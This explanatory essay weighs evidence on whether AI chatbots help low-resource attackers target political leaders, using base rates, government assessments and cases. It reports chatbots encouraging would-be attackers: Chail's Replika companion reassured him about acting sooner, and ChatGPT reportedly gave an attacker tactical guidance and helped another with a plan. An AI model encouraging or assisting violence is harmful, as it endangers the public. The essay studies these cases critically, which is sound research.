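The best-known worldwide count is in *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009), which records 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 of which killed the leader. That is about 2.3 attempts a year, of which roughly one in five succeeded. The 59 deaths are among the 298 attempts, although Reason's *Kill Joy* (2008) lists the two figures as if they were separate.

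To study how assassinations affect countries, Jones and Olken compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed. The comparison works because whether the leader dies often depends on luck. For the same reason, the outcome of a single attack is poor evidence of how capable the attacker was.

The count shows that attempts on leaders happened regularly long before AI, but it is only a rough baseline for low-resource attackers because it covers attempts by anyone, including organised groups. The average also hides changes over time, and there were many more countries, and so more leaders to attack, in 2004 than in 1875.

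Attacks are much rarer in any one country. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Secret Service* (2026) lists eight direct assaults on sitting American presidents since the Secret Service began officially protecting them in 1906. One of them killed John F. Kennedy. The list leaves out the attack that wounded Donald Trump in 2024, because he was then a former president running for office. As of late April 2026, the Secret Service had not said whether a security breach at a Washington press dinner that month counted as an assault on him.

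### What the Secret Service learned about attackers

The most detailed evidence about what attackers were like and what help they needed comes from the Exceptional Case Study Project, in which the Secret Service studied all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States from 1949 to 1996. The researchers examined court, medical and other records for every person and interviewed 24 of them. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) sets out the findings for police.

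Sixty-seven of the 83 acted alone and accounted for 68 of the 74 incidents. The other 16 were members of groups and carried out the remaining six. Presidents were the targets in 25 incidents, and the rest involved other politicians, judges, business executives and celebrities.

Few attackers had a purely political motive. Fein and Vossekuil list eight motives, most of them personal, such as fame, revenge for a perceived wrong, an end to personal pain, or attention for a problem. Some attackers chose a target to suit their motive and did not particularly dislike the person. In a 1999 journal article quoted by the politics site Good Authority, Fein and Vossekuil could name only one lone attacker who might have had a mainly political aim, Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Senator Robert F. Kennedy. They suspected that even he mostly wanted notoriety.

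The finding about fame may not hold for later attackers. Meloy and Amman (2016), in *Public Figure Attacks in the United States, 1995–2015*, studied 58 attackers in 56 incidents to update the Secret Service's work. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, an article by one of the two researchers, calls the near absence of a desire for fame the study's most striking result. Attackers may have changed, but the methods also differed. The later study found its cases mainly through internet searches, and attackers may admit in an interview to a desire for fame that no news report would mention. The two studies agree more on politics. Meloy and Amman (2024) wrote after the Butler attack, without commenting on that case, that attackers of American public figures are generally not driven by ideology.

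The Secret Service study found no profile that fitted its 83 subjects. They were between 16 and 73 years old, and almost half had attended college or graduate school. About two-thirds were described in the records as socially isolated. Few had been arrested for violent crime. Mental illness was rarely the main cause, although many had experienced serious depression or despair. More than half had had a major upheaval in the year before, such as a bereavement or losing a job.

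Most had used weapons before, but few had formal weapons training. People without that training therefore attacked public figures, or came close to doing so, when hardly anyone had internet search and nobody had a modern chatbot. AI did not make such attacks possible for the first time, although it might still enable more untrained people to attack, or make those who do more dangerous.

Almost all of the 83 developed their ideas over weeks, months or years rather than acting on impulse. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat, and fewer than a tenth of all 83 had threatened the target or told the police. But two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, often to family, friends or colleagues, or in a diary. The family's tip in the 2026 Washington case fits this pattern.

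The study covers only people who attacked or came close, with no comparison group. Many people are isolated and depressed and never hurt anyone, so these traits are of little use for predicting violence. Like the record of drone plots, the study also leaves out people who gave up. AI would be most likely to make a difference for those who gave up because they couldn't manage the preparations.

### Recent attacks in Japan and the United States

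Three recent attacks suggest that people can reach leaders, or former leaders, without AI. In July 2022 an attacker killed Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, at a campaign event. In April 2023 Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, escaped unhurt from an attack at another campaign event. In July 2024 an attacker wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. None of the three attackers used a drone as a weapon, although the FBI found that the Butler attacker had flown one near the rally site earlier that day.

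The best-known accounts of these attacks do not mention help from AI. This is strong evidence that Abe's killer had none, because he acted four months before the release of ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence for the other two attackers, who could have used a chatbot. Only Kishida was a head of government when he was attacked, so the other two cases are less informative about attacks on sitting leaders.

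### Why one bad year proves little

Suppose that a year passes with five attempts on national leaders, about twice the historical average, and that commentators blame AI. The simplest way to check is to assume that attempts happen independently at a steady 2.3 a year. The number in any one year then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the chance of five or more is

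1 − e^(−2.3) × (1 + 2.3 + 2.3²/2 + 2.3³/6 + 2.3⁴/24) ≈ 0.084.

Even with no change in the underlying rate, a year that bad would therefore come about 8% of the time, or roughly once every 12 years. The chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 58%. Real attempts probably cluster more than in the model, because wars and unrest produce several at once and some attackers copy others, which would make bad years even more common.

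A year with five or more attempts would still be some evidence of a change. If the rate had doubled to 4.6 a year, the chance of such a year would be about 49%, nearly six times the chance at the original rate. But anyone who already thought a doubling unlikely should still have doubts, particularly if they noticed the year only because it was bad. A quiet year would also prove little, since even at the doubled rate about half of all years would have four attempts or fewer.

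Four years of data would usually be enough to detect a doubling in the rate of attempts, provided that the old average was still right and researchers counted attempts the same way throughout. The chance of 15 or more attempts in four years is just under 5% at the old rate, compared with about 82% at the doubled rate. Researchers would then have to show that AI caused the increase, rather than a war, a run of bitter elections or better reporting.

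Smaller changes are much harder to detect. By the same standard, detecting a 25% increase would take nearly 50 years of worldwide data. In the United States alone, even a doubling could go unnoticed for a long time. Eight assaults in 120 years is an average of one every 15 years. At twice that rate, the chance of a decade without one would still be about 26%.

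## Which parts of an attack AI might ease

Attacks on leaders are so rare that counting them is unlikely to reveal AI's effect for years. Officials and researchers have mostly asked instead which of an attacker's tasks AI could make easier. Those tasks fall into five broad steps: forming the intention to attack, gathering information, planning, obtaining and preparing equipment, and carrying out the attack. Attackers don't always follow that order, and many people who form the intention go no further.

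*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) is one of the most detailed public assessments. Jonathan Hall wrote it as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. He lists seven ways in which generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, could add to terrorist harm. Five concern what people see and believe: cheaper propaganda, new kinds of propaganda, chatbots that radicalise their users, material that overwhelms content moderators, and disinformation that leaves society angrier. Only the other two, which Hall calls attack facilitation and attack innovation, concern the four later steps.

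*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, also gives the first step the most attention. Both assessments are about terrorism in general. The Secret Service found that few attackers of American public figures had a purely political motive, so a claim about recruits to a terrorist movement may not hold for someone who attacks a president to become famous.

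### Forming the intention

Hall considers radicalisation by chatbot the most difficult of his seven problems. A chatbot is patient and always available, and unlike an extremist forum, it responds to one person. He suggests that a lonely, unhappy user could end up in a closed loop with nobody to disagree. CSIS argues that a chatbot could act as a recruiter or mentor, taking the user's grievances seriously and encouraging the user to commit.

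There is little evidence on which parts of an attack AI might ease. In *Generative AI, Drones, and Terrorism*, a 2024 speech in London, Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, said he was relying on an "as yet unproven assumption" that terrorist words and images cause real-world harm. When he wrote his 2025 report, he knew of only one case worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack with the person planning it, and that man had decided to kill before he created the chatbot.

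Europol, the EU's police agency, reports in its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) that terrorists and violent extremists have used chatbots to boost recruitment and spread propaganda. This shows that they thought chatbots were worth trying, but it doesn't show that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. CSIS points out that most propaganda fails and that most isolated people never become terrorists.

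Before chatbots, people found encouragement from friends, relatives, recruiters and online forums, and sometimes from sources that nobody would think to restrict. Hall gives the example of a man who murdered a worshipper at a London mosque in 2017 and was obsessed with a BBC documentary. Unlike these sources, a chatbot can agree with almost anyone at any hour. That could matter for attacks on leaders, because someone with a private grievance may have no movement to join but could still find support from a chatbot.

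AI could also make people less likely to form the intention to attack. Hall mentions proposals for chatbots that would talk extremists out of violence. He also suggests that real videos of atrocities may recruit fewer people once viewers suspect that everything is fake.

### Information and plans

CSIS lists translation and research on targets among the tasks that AI could support, and Hall agrees that in principle a chatbot could research events and places. Both base this on what chatbots can do in general, and neither compares people who use a chatbot with people who use a search engine. CSIS accepts that much of the information is already online, but sees the main change as AI's ability to organise it and tailor it to the user more quickly.

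Attackers could already manage this step without AI, since those in the Secret Service's study did so almost entirely without the web. Speed also matters less to an attacker than to an office worker. Almost all of the attackers in the study took weeks or years, so they would have gained little from finishing an evening's reading in ten minutes. Translation probably matters more to an international movement than to a person who attacks the leader of their own country, and free translation websites existed before chatbots.

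According to CSIS, a chatbot can also assist with planning by suggesting ideas, advising on problems and helping the user revise. Hall thinks it could replace a specialist the attacker would otherwise have to know. But he calls the amount of practical help an "open question", and expects that any gains may be small and matter most to lone attackers.

Without AI, lone attackers are less able to plan, since they may have nobody to consult. But they could already find material to read. Europol reports that extremists of every ideology have shared tactics and instructions on social media and elsewhere online.

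Hall also gives reasons why a chatbot might disappoint an attacker. Chatbots sometimes invent things, and a beginner would struggle to notice. Safeguards slow the user down even when they eventually fail. A cautious attacker might also avoid asking an online service anything incriminating, though Hall expected this deterrent to weaken once people could easily run models on their own computers.

Hall wrote most of this in 2024, and such models have since become common. In May 2026 CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on a single sharing site. That count is a poor guide to how many could give competent advice, since many are small, old or slight variations on one another. Although much better models were available by then than Hall had considered, CSIS still concluded that AI's contribution to planning would probably be "evolutionary rather than transformational". The two assessments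 agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither measured how much AI helps attackers.

Hall left AI agents out of his assessment. In March 2026 a subcommittee chairman on the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in a letter that agents could sustain and adapt terrorist activities with little human oversight. He cited no cases, and was writing to ask Congress's audit office what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to carry out terrorism.

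### Equipment and the attack itself

A chatbot can explain a piece of equipment but can't pay for it, collect it or assemble it. Hall accepts that generative AI might give technical advice about weapons. He is more doubtful about new methods of attack, and notes that the standard example, biological and chemical agents, would require the user to already have expertise.

CSIS cites a charge sheet in India that reportedly accuses a bombing suspect of learning from YouTube and ChatGPT. This is an allegation, and because the suspect allegedly used both, it can't show what ChatGPT added beyond YouTube.

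AI might also help attackers pay for equipment. CSIS expects it to strengthen terrorist finances mainly through fraud, because many extremist organisations need money more urgently than exotic weapons. But criminals committed the same kinds of fraud before generative AI, and CSIS considers terrorists generally worse at it than professional criminals. Money may matter less to the smallest attackers, such as the 19-year-old in the Washington case, who allegedly paid with graduation money.

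Attackers may not want much technical help. CSIS describes terrorist groups as conservative because a new method may fail and testing it can attract the authorities' attention. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade. Europol found that most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells using relatively simple methods.

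These figures count the methods attackers used, but they don't show why attackers chose simple ones. Attackers may lack the skill for anything else, in which case better advice could change their choices. But they may also choose simple methods because those methods work, and then better advice would change little.

Published assessments attribute the least help to chatbots in the final step, carrying out the attack. CSIS writes, "Violence is difficult, and untrained individuals frequently fail during operational execution." It attributes these failures to stress, inexperience and poor organisation, which it says AI cannot eliminate. People prepare for stressful events by talking them through, so a chatbot might affect an attacker's nerve a little, but neither Hall nor CSIS offers evidence of this.

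The software inside a drone could matter in this step even if the attacker uses no chatbot, but official statements about it are very general. The Global Counterterrorism Forum (GCTF), a group of governments that cooperate against terrorism, warned in *Preventing Terrorist Exploitation of New, Emerging, and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) that the spread of drones and AI had "dramatically increased" the risk that terrorist groups would misuse them. In his 2024 speech, Hall said that criminals had already taken up drones and that terrorists would no doubt use them more. He argued for regulating drones like cars, with rules for users as well as manufacturers and no anonymity. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), he again saw a case for tighter control but acknowledged that the government also wants drones to contribute to economic growth.

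None of these official remarks about terrorists and drones refers to drones that fly themselves, and Hall's 2025 report explicitly excludes autonomous weapons. Anyone who cites the remarks as evidence that autonomy has made low-resource attackers more capable is therefore claiming more than the officials did.

### Wider access and its limits

Some writers expect technology to greatly increase the number of people who can do serious harm. In *Power to the People* (2020), the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin makes this argument from history. The book's summary begins, "Never have so many possessed the means to be so lethal." Cronin argues that robotics, cyber weapons, 3D printing, autonomous systems and AI have given ordinary people access to kinds of violence that states used to monopolise, and that governments have tried to stop the spread and are failing. She regards this as an old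 trend getting worse.

Her theory separates closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, according to a review in Small Wars Journal, social, political or economic forces restrict access to the technology. In an open one, the public can get the technology, and some people use it for violence, as happened with dynamite in the nineteenth century and the Kalashnikov rifle in the twentieth. Cronin writes in a blog post, *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, that the book aims to understand how the digital revolution changes terrorists' behaviour and then to envisage what that will mean in future, so it is partly a forecast.

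*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, applied similar reasoning to AI. It predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required human labour and expertise, and that more people would then be able to attack, more often and against more targets. People still discuss misuse partly in the paper's terms, but it came out more than four years before ChatGPT and, like Cronin's book, could not draw on experience with modern chatbots.

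Cronin's history is better evidence about physical tools than about advice. Dynamite let people do things that had been physically impossible for them, and to some extent drones do too. A chatbot supplies words, which the user still has to act on. Cronin could therefore be right about cheap drones even if chatbots added nothing. Extending her argument to chatbots requires a further reason to think that a lack of knowledge was holding people back.

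CSIS agrees that AI lets less-trained people do work once reserved for experts, but says that planning efficiently doesn't give an attacker experience, money or people they can trust. It predicts a "modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" but no dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. It adds that even small improvements matter where lone attackers are already a significant risk.

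Hall describes a blunter version of this view, which holds that generative AI poses no new problem because terrorists will exploit it as they exploit vans. On this view, the absence of attacks that depended on AI also suggests that the issue may be overblown. Hall finds the argument plausible, but his main worry about acting on it is that lawmakers took many years to respond to the harms of the internet and could repeat the mistake with AI.

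Official assessments across Europe give this side some support. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, reviewed 41 reports by security and intelligence services in 23 EU countries, most of them published in 2025. They found that the terrorist threat had persisted but had not fundamentally changed. However, a modest gain in the competence of a few lone attackers might not show up in a national threat level.

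Hall reports that attacks by lone actors in Western countries rose from 32 in 2023 to 52 in 2024, while chatbots were spreading quickly. Hall doesn't connect the rise with AI, and many other things changed between those two years, including the course of the war in Gaza.

Like the Secret Service's study, the evidence for physical limits leaves out people who gave up because they couldn't manage the preparations. CSIS bases its point about stress and inexperience on attackers who got far enough to fail in public.

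### Whether advice differs from information

Both sides accept that much of the relevant information was available before chatbots, and neither thinks a chatbot can do an attacker's physical work. They disagree mainly about whether advice that responds to the user is fundamentally different from information the user can look up.

In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, a paper about toxins, Alexe (2026) gives reasons to think AI might ease parts of an attack. Alexe accepts that generative AI leaves the physical constraints in place. But a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, organize scattered information and remember what the user has already said. People who use a search engine have to know what to ask for and judge which of many pages applies to them. A chatbot can do part of that judging for them.

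Learning to swim shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. A beginner who keeps swallowing water may get nothing from a book, because reading it won't show them which mistake they are making. A coach on the telephone could probably work that out by asking a few questions. This is a different kind of help, even if everything the coach says is also in the book. But the coach can't see the swimmer, so has to rely on the swimmer's own description, and can't help someone who won't get into the pool.

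Writers who think responsive advice matters also disagree about whom it helps. Alexe expects it to make people with some relevant background more confident. CSIS emphasises inexperienced people, and thinks AI can make information much easier for them to find and use. Both could be right about different tasks. A beginner may benefit most from help with tasks that are mainly reading, while in a laboratory only someone with training may be able to describe a problem well enough to get a useful answer. Alexe's conclusion about toxins therefore doesn't show who would benefit in an attack on a political leader, since many past attackers used methods that needed little science.

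A chatbot seems to be more than a faster search engine, because it can identify a user's particular mistake rather than just find a page. This doesn't necessarily have much effect on attacks, since it helps only people who are stuck for lack of an answer, not those who lose their nerve or whose parents call the police.

Researchers could partly test this disagreement with harmless tasks. If a chatbot only speeds up looking things up, people who have one should finish sooner than people with a search engine, but about the same number should finish. If its advice differs in kind from what a search engine offers, some people who would have given up with a search engine should succeed. The claim in an assessment that AI makes planning "easier" could mean either result. Saving time for people who would have succeeded anyway is a much smaller change than increasing the number who can succeed.

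## Plots in which attackers used AI

Hall knew of only one case in which an attacker appeared to have discussed a plan with a chatbot, that of Jaswant Singh Chail. Police arrested Chail, then 19, on Christmas Day 2021 in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. This is the closest well-documented case to a low-resource attacker using AI against a political leader, since the Queen was Britain's head of state and Chail acted alone, without military training or large funds.

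Chail's chatbot, which he called Sarai, came from Replika, an app that lets people create an artificial companion and talk to it. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He had the app for little more than three weeks, an average of over 200 messages a day.

Chail pleaded guilty, so no jury considered the chatbot's role. The fullest public account is *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), which the judge delivered after hearing six days of psychiatric evidence. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital.

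The dates show that the chatbot did not give Chail the idea. Chail told a psychiatrist he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre in British-ruled India. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, partly to get closer to the royal family. He looked up the family's Christmas plans in September, bought his weapon on 9 November, and did not join Replika until 2 December. Hilliard also found that the idea of killing the Queen came before Chail's mental illness and was not a product of it.

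The chatbot's replies sometimes discouraged Chail and sometimes encouraged him. On 11 December, after he said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 22 December he asked whether he could act sooner than planned, and it reassured him. Two days later it told him it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

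Two of the three psychiatrists thought the chatbot might have strengthened Chail's resolve. Dr Brown, who was treating him, described him as lonely, depressed and suicidal, and so particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, disagreed with Brown about whether Chail was psychotic or autistic, but also thought the app's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard recorded both opinions without ruling on how much difference the encouragement had made. He accepted that by Christmas Chail was psychotic and believed he would join Sarai after death. Chail told Brown that this prospect had been quite a big part of his motivation.

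The chatbot may also have helped to end the attack. Chail told police two months later that he gave himself up because, once inside the grounds, he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this account. There is some reason to doubt it, because a suspect has an interest in saying that he stopped by choice, and an officer had already seen Chail and begun to approach him.

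Chail had chosen his target and weapon before he sent the chatbot his first message, so his case is weak support for Hall's warning that "terrorist chatbots" could become a new route to radicalisation. It better fits a narrower worry, that an agreeable chatbot could keep someone committed to a plan they already have. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, examined the evidence behind Hall's warning, partly because the warning might influence policy.

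### Three questions to ask about each case

Three questions help to distinguish use of AI from uplift in an attack or plot: what the attacker used AI for, whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere (the baseline), and whether AI changed the outcome (the counterfactual).

Chail used the chatbot mainly for company and reassurance. In the judge's account, the closest it came to giving him practical information was saying that the Queen would be at a castle, according to Chail's journal. Newspapers had reported that week that she would spend Christmas at Windsor.

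Chail could not easily have got the reassurance from other people, since most friends would have been horrified. But he already had a source of encouragement in his own mind. He said that since childhood he had seen or heard four figures, whom he sometimes called angels, and he told Blackwood that they had assured him he was on the right path. He came to believe that one of them was speaking to him through the app. The app may have made the encouragement more convincing because it answered in words he had not written.

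Chail would probably have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, because he had made most of his preparations before he downloaded the app. The chatbot could have affected when he went, since he booked his train on the day it reassured him about acting sooner. If his own account is right, it also affected his decision to surrender. Asking only whether AI "contributed to the attack" would miss the possibility that the chatbot hastened the attack and later stopped it.

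Nothing in the judge's account suggests that the chatbot made Chail more capable. Any effect it had was on what he wanted to do, so his uplift was probably zero.

### Politicians as targets in 2025 and 2026

Very few similar cases are public, even though chatbots have improved enormously since 2021 and far more people use them. Accounts of the arrests in Antwerp and over the Washington plot do not mention AI. The clearest recent case of documented AI use by someone targeting politicians involves threats rather than an attack.

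A man named Lidderdale pleaded guilty to sending threats to politicians in Ohio, including the governor but no head of state or government. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators who examined his devices found he had used ChatGPT to discuss his crimes and the charges he might face. According to Townhall, he told the chatbot that he had already posted threatening letters, and asked what sentence he could receive and what federal prison was like.

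Lidderdale asked ChatGPT about legal consequences, which a criminal lawyer or many websites could have explained. He had already posted his letters, so the answers could not have helped him send them. They might have encouraged or discouraged him from sending more, but the published accounts give no sign of either. A headline saying that a man who threatened to kill a governor had consulted ChatGPT would be true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had helped him make the threat.

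The most serious recent case involving a sitting leader is the shooting at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner on 25 April 2026. Prosecutors charged Cole Tomas Allen with attempting to assassinate the president, according to the US Department of Justice's *Suspect in White House Correspondents’ Dinner Shooting Charged* (2026). The charge is still an allegation. Court documents describe an ordinary online search for the event nearly three weeks earlier, according to upstart's *New details emerge after alleged Trump assassination attempt* (2026), but that doesn't count as documented use of AI. If evidence of chatbot use emerges at trial, the same three questions will apply to it.

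There could be more cases than are publicly known, because many files stay closed until trial. But the lack of known cases may have a simpler explanation, since few people attack politicians and most attackers don't need anything a chatbot offers.

### Attacks on other people

Researchers have more cases to study if they include attacks on other targets. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT for technical and tactical guidance, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Trump, then president-elect, was not there. The attacker was a serving soldier in the US Army's special forces, with years of training and colleagues who had even more, so his case is weak evidence of how much a chatbot helps a beginner.

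The Irish Examiner also describes a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who stabbed three girls at a school in May 2025 and had allegedly written a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot's help. Teenagers wrote manifestos without AI, and a manifesto does not make an attack easier, though it may matter a good deal to an attacker who wants attention.

One British prosecution offers something unusually close to a comparison of one person's efforts with and without a chatbot. Prosecutors told Winchester Crown Court that a 22-year-old man had travelled to Somalia to join the Islamic State group, struggled to find anyone to guide him, and then turned to an AI chatbot to make contact. MCAC's *Man went to Somalia ‘in attempt to join Isis’* describes his attempt as a failure. If the prosecution is right, he turned to AI when he was already stuck, which is when help should matter most, and still failed.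 One man's failure proves little about anyone else, but it shows why an account of a plot should include what the person had tried before using the chatbot.

| Case | Use of AI | Same help elsewhere? | Changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, 2021 | Company and reassurance | Partly | Possibly the date and the surrender |
| Ohio threats, 2025 | Questions about legal consequences | Yes | No sign of it |
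| Las Vegas, 2025 | Technical and tactical guidance | Probably, for a trained soldier | Unknown |
| Pirkkala, 2025 | Allegedly a manifesto and a plan | Probably | Unknown |
| Somalia, 2025 | Allegedly making contact with a group | Apparently not easily | Apparently not; the bid failed |

The column on use is the most complete, and the last column involves the most guesswork, partly because investigators' best source is the chat log.

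### Why chat logs answer the first question best

A chat log normally records what the user typed, what the chatbot answered and when. Few other sources about an attacker's preparation are as good, because friends forget conversations, suspects lie about them, and nobody records what a person reads in a library. But a log can be incomplete, because a person may delete chats, use several services or run a model on their own computer.

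A shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people, shows that chat logs may establish little beyond the fact that someone used AI. A year later, after prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said that the accused had asked for advice before the attack and compared the chatbot to a person giving it, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had given factual answers, WTOP reports. Neither side disputes that the conversations took place, but they disagree about whether those conversations make OpenAI responsible.

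Uthmeier and OpenAI disagree mostly about responsibility rather than uplift. Under criminal law, a person can be guilty of helping with a crime that would have happened without the help, so Uthmeier could be right about the law even if the chatbot made no difference to the attack. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle whether the chatbot made a difference either, because a factual answer can still help someone who would not have found it alone.

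To answer the second question, investigators can check whether the same information was on the open web at the time. But a specialist who already knows the answer will find a matching page much faster than an attacker who doesn't know the right search terms. It would be fairer to check the attacker's own search history to see whether they had found similar material before or given up looking for it.

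The third question is the hardest because the log contains only what happened. Finding that a plotter used AI is, by itself, weak evidence that AI made a difference. Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% belief that AI made a difference in a particular plot, and that half of all plotters would ask a chatbot something about their plans even if the answers made no difference. Assuming the log is complete, the investigator is certain to find AI use if it made a difference, and has a 50% chance of finding it if it didn't. Finding it therefore doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 18%.

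If nine in ten plotters would consult a chatbot anyway, finding that a plotter used one raises the probability that AI contributed from 10% to only about 11%. Use becomes weaker evidence of a contribution as chatbots become more ordinary, although journalists tend to treat each new case as confirmation. Finding that a plotter did not use AI remains just as informative, because it rules out any contribution.

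The contents of a chat log can change the estimate of how much AI helped an attacker far more than the log's existence can. For example, the timing of events can be evidence for or against AI having helped. Chail bought his weapon before joining Replika, which counts against the chatbot having helped him get it. If someone fails at a task for weeks, asks a chatbot about it and succeeds the next day, the answer probably helped, though persistence or a friend's advice might also explain the success.

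If a plan repeats an odd error from a chatbot's answer, the attacker almost certainly relied on that answer. This doesn't establish uplift, because without the chatbot the attacker might have used a correct source and done better.

### The ICCT's collection of plots

Single cases are hard to interpret, so an obvious next step is to collect more of them. CSIS quotes a complaint that claims about AI and terrorism often rest on speculative worst cases rather than demonstrated use. In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova. The analysis examines violent plots whose planners used chatbots and compares them with what experts had predicted.

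The ICCT collected plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI played an operational role. It left out the much larger number of extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda. This makes the collection more relevant to uplift, because an AI-made poster is not evidence of whether its maker could carry out an attack.

The text reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots since the beginning of 2025, but then says that its analysis covers twelve violent plots. The twelfth may date from before 2025, or the researchers may have added it late. The difference hardly matters for judging uplift, since either number of cases is too small to be very informative.

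The ICCT describes the plots as "supported by AI chatbots" and says that AI is "already facilitating terrorism". Those words imply that AI had an effect, but what the plots have in common is only that somebody used it. The analysis opens with a teenager whom Canadian police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he used AI in the potential planning, and most other details are still secret. The available information answers the question about use only vaguely and doesn't answer the other two.

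Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, drew on a separate database they had compiled for the publication Militant Wire. They describe plotters using AI to learn about a subject and to visualise and refine their plans. Hall and CSIS had expected chatbots to affect these steps, so the cases make their predictions about use more credible.

The surge in the title is harder to interpret. Chatbot use was growing quickly in the general population, so a rise in plots involving AI would be expected even if plotters adopted chatbots at the same rate as everyone else. Police also became more likely to check for chatbot use and to mention it. A count of plots in which suspects used smartphones would have surged around 2010, but that would not have shown that smartphones caused more plots.

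A useful comparison would have to include plots in which the attackers didn't use AI. The ICCT's collection excludes such plots by design, and nobody knows how many there were, because in most terrorism investigations the public never learns whether the suspect used AI.

If researchers obtained the files on every plot in the same countries, they could check whether plotters who used AI had got further with their preparations by the time of arrest than those who did not. They would have to allow for differences between the two groups, since younger suspects probably use chatbots more and have less money and experience. The comparison would also be distorted if chatbot use made some plotters easier to catch. Even so, it would be better evidence about uplift than a longer list of plots chosen because the plotters used AI.

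Automated databases can worsen the confusion between AI use and uplift. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor that is labelled as AI-generated, classes AI's role as "pivotal" because chatbots provided information that facilitated harm. A public library that provided the same information would also meet that standard. The entry does not include an estimate of what the attackers would have done without chatbots, so a researcher who counted such entries as evidence of uplift would be counting cases of use.

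### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

Researchers can also ask people who used AI whether it helped. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, did this for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a 2026 study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its rival offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

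Overall, she found that both factions routinely used AI in their work, including for planning, technical support and reviews of past operations. In an interview reported in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, she said that adoption had been faster and more systematic than researchers had thought, with dedicated units and organised training. This contradicts the earlier view that jihadist groups were slow to adopt AI and used it mostly for propaganda.

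Accounts of the study differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, whereas the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and specialists who were last involved in 2024. If so, they were describing chatbots that are now at least two years old, whenever the interviews took place. Their experience could understate what current models offer, or overstate it if safeguards have improved since.

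Testimony like this is good evidence of AI use. If several people from different units separately describe the same training sessions, the simplest explanation is that the sessions took place. Insiders can also reveal uses that no outsider would have thought to ask about. With about two interviews per person, Juelich could check whether a story stayed the same. But interviewing the same person again doesn't add another witness, and comrades who have talked together for years may share a version of events that none of them saw in full.

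The interviews are much weaker evidence that AI made the group more effective. Some former members strongly believed it did. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told Juelich, as quoted in the Washington Examiner. But that fighter never saw how the same events would have gone without AI. Interviewees may also exaggerate to interest a researcher, or credit AI with work they would rather not admit to doing themselves.

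Survivorship bias is a further problem. A chatbot's bad advice about dangerous work could kill the person who followed it, so members for whom the advice worked, or at least did no harm, are more likely to be among the 27 interviewed. The size of this bias is unknown, but it would make AI look more reliable than it was.

The ICCT writes that the study "demonstrated" how terrorist groups use chatbots to improve their operations, which is a stronger claim than interviews can support. Juelich is more careful and acknowledges limits to the research, according to Small Wars Journal. The journal adds that, for now, any uplift may be limited to planning and troubleshooting. Researchers could get firmer evidence by comparing the operations of units that had received AI training with those of units that had not yet received it, using records from sources other than the militants. Commanders may have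 trained their best units first, so researchers would also need to know how the units compared before the training.

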